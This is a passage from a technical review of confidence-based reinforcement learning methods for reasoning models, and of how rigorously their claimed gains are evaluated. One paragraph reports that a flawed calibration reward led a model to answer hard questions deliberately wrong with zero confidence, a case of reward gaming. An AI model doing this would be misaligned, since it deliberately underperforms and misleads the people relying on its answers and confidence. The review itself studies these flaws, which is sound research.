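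On the 2025 AIME, models trained with CAPO were better than those trained with GRPO at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The ranking scores were 0.78 for CAPO and 0.63 for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.79 and 0.54 with a 7-billion-parameter one. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. The ranking scores compare answers to the same question, so they depend only on problems with both right and wrong answers, of which there are at most 30. When confidence helped choose the final answer on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, CAPO's accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than GRPO's with both models, or about three problems out of 60.

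### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². For the question with a 20% chance of success, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
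|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p and negative when q is more than twice p. A guess with greatly overstated confidence therefore gets a lower average reward than declining to answer, although a guess with accurately stated confidence still gets slightly more. At q = p the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

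That last property depends on the weight of the squared term. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) doubled that weight. An answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, then earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model earns more by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 53% to almost 0% on the easiest questions in one mathematics dataset. On a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Accuracy hardly changed on another mathematics dataset, so a flawed reward doesn't always cause a visible drop.

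With the original weight, Damani and colleagues got these results:

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, same models | correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets, same models | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | correctness | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
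| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement comes from the reward. A separate model trained to judge finished answers matched RLCR's calibration in mathematics and did better on ranking (0.78), but it requires running a second large model.

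Later comparisons give mixed results on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three seeds and measured 68.2% accuracy on mathematics with RLCR, against 70.6% with GRPO. In single runs of smaller models, RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO at 4 billion parameters and 3.4 points more accurate at 1.7 billion. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR lowered accuracy on Qwen3-8B. Their method, DCPO, avoids this loss by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

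Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to a conflict between raising accuracy and keeping confidence in line with it. In an overconfident model, they argue, reinforcing right answers also raises confidence, which is already too high. But their calculation leaves out how rising accuracy affects the gap between confidence and accuracy. In their idealised setting, an update that reinforces right answers raises accuracy at least as fast as average confidence, so the gap can't widen. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain the loss of calibration, though that loss may be real.

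GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undermine a calibration reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene experiments, rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, and accuracy was nearly the same.

For example, suppose an outcome happens 70% of the time and three rollouts predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction gets an average advantage of −0.09 without dividing by the spread of the rewards, but +0.44 with the division. This is because the rewards are more spread out when the outcome doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The result doesn't carry over directly to RLCR, where each answer has its own verdict, but a group whose answers all get the same verdict has the same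 structure and could have the same bias. Tan and colleagues left the division out.

### Feeding trained confidence back into the update

Fan and colleagues' CREDO (Confidence REaDOut) adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust this value directly, whereas a model that writes its confidence as a number learns to adjust it only through the reward.

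CREDO also uses the confidence to weight the update on each answer:

weight = 1 + κ × (|correctness − confidence| − group average of the same quantity)

The weight stays between 0.5 and 2, and κ is 0.25 for mathematics and 0.5 for code. If A and C have a confidence of 0.8 and B and D have 0.2, the mathematics setting strengthens the updates for B and C by 7.5% and weakens those for A and D by the same amount. SCARL adjusts the updates in the same direction, but this method uses a confidence that the model has learned to match to correctness.

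The table gives mathematics results for one seed with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.820 | 0.174 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.837 | 0.167 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.846 | 0.222 |
| CREDO without weighting | 72.1% | 0.904 | 0.122 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.933 | 0.094 |

These ranking figures pool answers to different questions, so they aren't comparable with CAPO's.

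On code, the weighting raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.4%. The ablations are hard to interpret. Removing the model's written analysis of its uncertainty, or the training credit for that analysis, lowered mathematics accuracy to 70.9% and 69.6%, respectively. Either removal eliminates CREDO's entire lead over GRPO, so either the parts work only in combination or the full run scored high by chance. CREDO also led in the main comparison over three seeds, which supports the overall gain but does not show how much of it comes from the weighting. Fan and colleagues also added the same weighting to RLCR and DCPO, but it did not produce comparable gains.

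### Whether trained confidence is still a trustworthy measurement

Confidence can score well on the measure it was trained for and badly on others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, because it kept choosing from a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, while average confidence was 9.7% lower. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model tries, and before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

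In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measured what share of mathematics questions a model could answer, starting with the ones it was surest of, while keeping errors to 5%. The share was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with CARE, their method of rewarding confidence relative to other answers, although both models had 73.1% overall accuracy. A small average calibration error therefore doesn't guarantee that the most confident answers are safe to accept.

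The trained confidence may also differ from the probability that the answer is correct. CREDO trains its confidence towards the midpoint between an answer's own correctness and its group's success rate. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model solves half the time, the ideal output in a group of eight is about 0.73 rather than 0.9. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because it makes the target less noisy.

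Two further risks can be inferred, though these papers don't test them. Confidence is trained to predict the checker's verdict, so if the checker rejects correct answers, the model learns to assign them low confidence. And when a method trains confidence to separate right from wrong rollouts, that separation becomes a less reliable warning sign during training, because it can improve on the training questions without improving on others. A safer check would use questions outside the training data, hand-checked verdicts, and a measure the training didn't target, such as how often repeated answers agree.

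## Judging whether the added signal helped

Most of the evidence for confidence methods comes from the people who designed them. Each team chooses its own model, training questions and test settings, so readers can't directly compare a 3-point gain in one paper with a 6-point gain in another. The closest thing to a common test is the comparison Ke and colleagues ran to evaluate SCARL.

### Nine methods with one recipe

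Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 150 steps on the DAPO problems, with 512 questions per batch, eight rollouts per question and at most 4,096 tokens per answer. Every five steps, the model generated 32 answers to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average pass@32 at each method's best checkpoint, and the same comparison for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Built on | 4B model | 1.7B model |
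|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO | – | 66.0 | 54.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | – | 66.9 | 55.6 |
| GSPO | – | 66.2 | 56.4 |
| SAPO | – | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| DAPO | – | 67.1 | 55.8 |
| Entropy bonus | GRPO | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| SEED-GRPO | Dr. GRPO | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| UCAS | DAPO | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| SCARL | DAPO | 69.5 | 58.0 |

The fairest comparison for each confidence method is with the algorithm it modifies. Measured this way, the entropy bonus lowered the score by 1.3 points on the larger model and raised it by 0.9 on the smaller one. SEED-GRPO changed scores by less than half a point, as expected for a method that changes no update by more than 2%. UCAS lowered scores by more than 7 points on both models, and SCARL raised them by more than 2 on both. The comparison left out ACE, CDE, ICPO and ProGRPO, so its results can't be used to rank confidence methods in general.

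Ke and colleagues call the comparison compute-matched, but they matched only the number of steps and the batch size, not the extra rollouts that DAPO's filter requires. They list a generation batch of 2,048 for DAPO and a training batch of 512, which implies at least four times as many rollouts per update as GRPO. SCARL's lead over DAPO is therefore a fair comparison, but its 3.5-point lead over GRPO was not measured at equal compute.

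Their pass@32 also differs from the usual one. They draw 32 answers at random, with replacement, from the 32 they already have, so a problem with c correct answers scores 1 − (1 − c/32)³². A problem scores 0.64 with one correct answer and 0.87 with two, whereas the standard formula gives 1 in both cases. A method can therefore raise this score by solving the same problems more often, without solving any new ones.

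### The conflict over UCAS

Xie and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests of UCAS. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, UCAS averaged 56.7%, ahead of SEED-GRPO at 54.7% and DAPO at 50.5%, and the order was the same on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In their four-seed test, UCAS led DAPO by 6.6 points, several times the standard error, so a lucky run doesn't explain the lead. A loss of more than 7 points on two other models is also unlikely to be due to chance.

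| | Xie and colleagues | Ke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3-Base, 1.7B and 4B |
| Training questions | harder part of MATH | DAPO problems |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 8 |
| Longest answer | 3,072 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Main score | one answer, always taking the likeliest token | pass@32 |
| UCAS minus DAPO, larger model | +6.2 | −7.2 |

The choice of score alone can't account for the reversal. Xie and colleagues also measured pass@32 on the AMC problems, where UCAS scored 92.2% and DAPO scored 88.1%.

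The model family could matter, since the same confidence score separates right from wrong answers much better on some models than on others. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem, it answered 58% correctly on MATH-500 but none on the newer 2025 AIME. Qwen3-14B-Base had almost the same scores, so both families probably saw MATH-500 in training. UCAS also beat DAPO by an average of 4.8 points on two programming benchmarks and a general knowledge test, where memorised mathematics problems would not help.

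The length limit could matter indirectly, because UCAS tends to lengthen answers. If Qwen3 already writes close to 4,096 tokens, the limit would cut off some of the longer answers before they finish. Comparing the share of truncated answers under each method would show whether this happened. The different training questions and smaller groups could also contribute, but neither paper varies them separately.

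Ke and colleagues made a reasonable effort with the settings for UCAS. They ran it with both the defaults in its published code and the values its paper recommends, and reported the better result. For SCARL, however, they chose the temperature by testing five values with a Qwen3 model on the same benchmarks.

People who develop a method adjust it until it works in their own setup, and they have less reason to do that for a competing method. This applies to Xie and colleagues' DAPO baseline too. It averaged 48.2% over four seeds, while Dr. GRPO scored 51.4% with the same base model in SEED-GRPO's experiments. SEED-GRPO and UCAS both averaged 54.7%, over three and four runs respectively. The setups differ, but part of UCAS's lead may come from a weak baseline. One listed DAPO score, 30.5% on AIME, also can't come from the stated protocol of one answer to each of 30 problems, because nine correct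 answers give 30.0% and ten give 33.3%.

The low scores in Ke and colleagues' UCAS runs look more like failed training than a slightly worse method. UCAS multiplies most updates by factors between about 0.8 and 1.3 and otherwise follows DAPO, yet its best checkpoint on the 1.7B model was only 1.5 points above the untrained model. A simple first test is to set both of its strength settings to zero, which should reproduce DAPO. If it doesn't, the code has an error. If it does, the next step is to run the same code on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the MATH questions, then change one setting at a time.

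### What thirty problems can show

Much of the evidence on both sides rests on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If a model answers each problem once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ 30)

At 40% this is 8.9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction.

Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, because only the problems where they disagree matter. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The chance that all the disagreements favour the same model is 25% with three disagreements, 12.5% with four and about 3% with six. So chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when one model wins at least six disagreements and loses none, which is a gain of 20 points on a 30-problem test. UCAS's lead over DAPO on the 2024 AIME was about four problems.

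Sampling many answers per problem removes some of this noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and found that AIME scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluations on benchmarks as small as AIME. When they retested published models under the same conditions, many of the reported gains disappeared, and gains on the 2024 AIME often failed to carry over to the 2025 one.

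Tu and colleagues later ran a similar check, averaging each model's score over 32 answers per problem. One small model's 2024 AIME score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and another's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. DAPO's developers had already averaged their 32-billion-parameter model's score over 32 answers, and it changed only from 50.0% to 51.6%.

### How many training runs are enough

Repeated evaluation doesn't capture the randomness of training. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated one fine-tuning recipe with only the training seed changed, and the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for sampling would suggest. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on this variation:

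runs per method = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gain²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants are set to give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level. In *What Broke & Why*, σ is about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. If that many runs were required, almost no result on confidence methods would count as established.

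Other work suggests that averages over several benchmarks vary less between runs. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six benchmarks, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning results are reproducible to about 2 points. If σ is 1 point, four runs per method are enough to detect a 2-point gain. No fixed number of seeds suits every study, so researchers have to measure the variation in their own setup.

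One run per method is rarely enough to show that the added signal helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 result from Atari games in which comparing average scores from five runs made a useless change look beneficial at least half the time. This is expected if any positive difference counts as an improvement.

Running both methods with the same seeds makes it easier to judge whether the added signal helped. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.89 points over GRPO, but its method did better in all three same-seed pairs of runs (p = 0.027). Results are more mixed in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which tests a variant of GRPO that favours rare correct solutions. The table shows the variant's lead over GRPO on AIME problems.

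| Seed | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +2.3 |

The main experiment happened to use the seed with the largest gain in every column. Judging from that seed alone, the variant would seem to improve accuracy on single answers, but the results from the other two seeds don't support this. The gain at pass@256 appears with all three seeds, though most of it would not have shown up if the evaluation had stopped at 32 answers.

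### Applying the same tests to SCARL

Ke and colleagues report one score per setting, from the best of 30 checkpoints as measured on the test benchmarks. This selection raises some methods' scores more than others. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), GRPO averaged 56.2% at its best checkpoint and 53.8% at its last over five seeds, while the competing method fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%. Choosing the best checkpoint can therefore change the gap between two methods by about 2 points, nearly as much as SCARL's lead over DAPO. SCARL's lead doesn't depend entirely on this choice, since SCARL still scored an average of 1.6 points above the next-best method over the last ten checkpoints.

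The average also gives the small benchmarks a lot of weight, because all five benchmarks count equally regardless of size. One AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points, while one MATH-500 problem changes it by 0.04. On the 4B model, SCARL beat DAPO by 4.9 points on the AMC problems, 2.9 on the 2024 AIME and 5.1 on the 2025 AIME, which together amount to about four and a half problems. SCARL lost almost three problems on Minerva and gained about half a problem on MATH-500, so its net lead is about two problems out of the 872 in the five benchmarks.

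In 10 of SCARL's 16 pairings of model and base method, the score rose on one of the two AIME sets and fell on the other. With SAPO on the 4B model, for example, the AIME 2024 score rose by 7.7 points and the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.1. A real improvement in solving competition problems should usually raise both scores. Results on the larger benchmarks are more reassuring, with average gains across the 16 pairings of 1.2 points on Minerva and 0.5 on MATH-500.

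The comparison includes four pairs of near-repeats, which give a rough idea of the noise. SEED-GRPO is almost the same algorithm as Dr. GRPO, and their averages differ by 0.1 points in one pair and 0.4 in another. The version of SCARL that ignores correctness changes GSPO's updates by only about 3%. Its average differs from GSPO's by 0.2 points, although it scored 5.8 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 4.6 lower on the 2025 AIME. SCARL at a temperature of 10 also makes only small changes, but it scored 1.7 points below GSPO. These four differences suggest that the gap between the averages of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

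By that standard, SCARL's average gain of 1.0 points over 16 pairings is probably real. The headline gain of 2.4 points is less reliable because it is the largest of the 16. If SCARL's true gain were 1 point in every pairing, noise of this size would make the largest measured gain about 2.6 points. One point is therefore a better estimate of what SCARL adds.

### Gains over GRPO and gains over DAPO

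DAPO fixes several known problems with GRPO, so a method that beats only GRPO may be fixing a problem that DAPO already fixes. The table gives average gains in pass@32 on MATH-500 for ACE and on all five benchmarks for SCARL.

| | Models | Gain over GRPO | Gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| SCARL | 4 | +1.3 | +1.7 |

On one of the four models, SCARL's gain was smaller over DAPO than over GRPO, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overlap with DAPO's looser clipping. On average, the gain appeared larger over DAPO. GRPO's tighter clip may limit SCARL's effect, but the two averages differ by less than half a point, so the difference may be noise.

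Both methods bring GRPO roughly to DAPO's level. GRPO with SCARL scored 0.2 and 0.5 points above plain DAPO on two models and 0.9 points below it on the other two. A gain over plain GRPO therefore doesn't show that a confidence signal offers anything that DAPO lacks. The signal could still be useful if it reaches similar scores with fewer rollouts, but testing this requires comparing the methods with the same amount of sampling.

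### Tests by other people and on other models

Researchers other than the developers have tested several of the methods. These researchers were all developing methods of their own, and the models and scores vary, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | Developers' gain | Gain in another team's test | Other team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | +2.4 | +1.2 to +1.3 | ICPO |
| Entropy bonus | +0.7 to +3.2 | −1.3 to +0.9 | SCARL |
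| RL-ZVP | +2.8 to +5.2 | +0.1 to +0.3 | Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization |
| SEED-GRPO | +5.2 | −0.4 to +0.1 | SCARL |
| UCAS | +6.1 to +6.2 | −7.7 to −7.2 | SCARL |

Every method did worse when other researchers tested it than when its developers did. Developers tend to publish their best settings, and competitors tend to use settings that suit their own method, so the true gains probably lie between those in the two columns.

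There is also little evidence about whether these methods help much larger models. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters for SCARL, 7 billion for UCAS, 8 billion for ACE and 14 billion for ICPO, whose gain over GRPO at that size was under 1 point.

Testing several model families helps only if the conditions suit each one. One of SCARL's four models is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate long reasoning. Before further training, and with a 4,096-token limit, it had a pass@32 of 26.1% on the 2024 AIME, meaning that it solved that share of problems at least once in 32 attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768 tokens, and it scored 28.7% with a single answer per problem. The shorter limit evidently cut off most of its reasoning. Training with plain GRPO raised its pass@32 to 59.5%, but much of that improvement may come from learning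 to finish within the limit. Results for this model are therefore weaker evidence of whether SCARL improves reasoning.

### A checklist

Each check below rules out a specific alternative explanation for a gain.

| Check | How to do it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched compute | Give both methods the same total number of rollouts and tokens, including discarded ones | The gain comes from extra sampling |
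| Strong baseline | Compare with DAPO or better, and try as many settings for it as for the new method | The method repairs a known fault or beats a neglected baseline |
| Several seeds | Train both methods with the same seeds, report every run, and add runs if the spread is large | The gain is a lucky run |
| Separate test data | Choose checkpoints and settings on other problems; include problems newer than the model | The gain comes from selection or memorised answers |
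| pass@1 and large k | Report avg@k and pass@k up to at least 256, with more answers than k | The model repeats known solutions more often, or gains variety but loses accuracy |
| Several model families | Include larger models and at least one from outside the Qwen family, with a length limit that rarely cuts off answers | The gain depends on one model or on learning to be brief |
| Control that ignores the outcome | Weight sure and unsure answers the same way whether right or wrong, with changes as large as the full method's | Any reweighting by confidence would do |
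| Control with a constant weight | Multiply all right answers by the method's average factor for right answers, and likewise for wrong ones | The gain comes from the balance between reinforcement and penalty |
| Control with shuffled confidence | Swap the weights at random among answers to the same question with the same outcome | Uneven weights help even when they have nothing to do with confidence |
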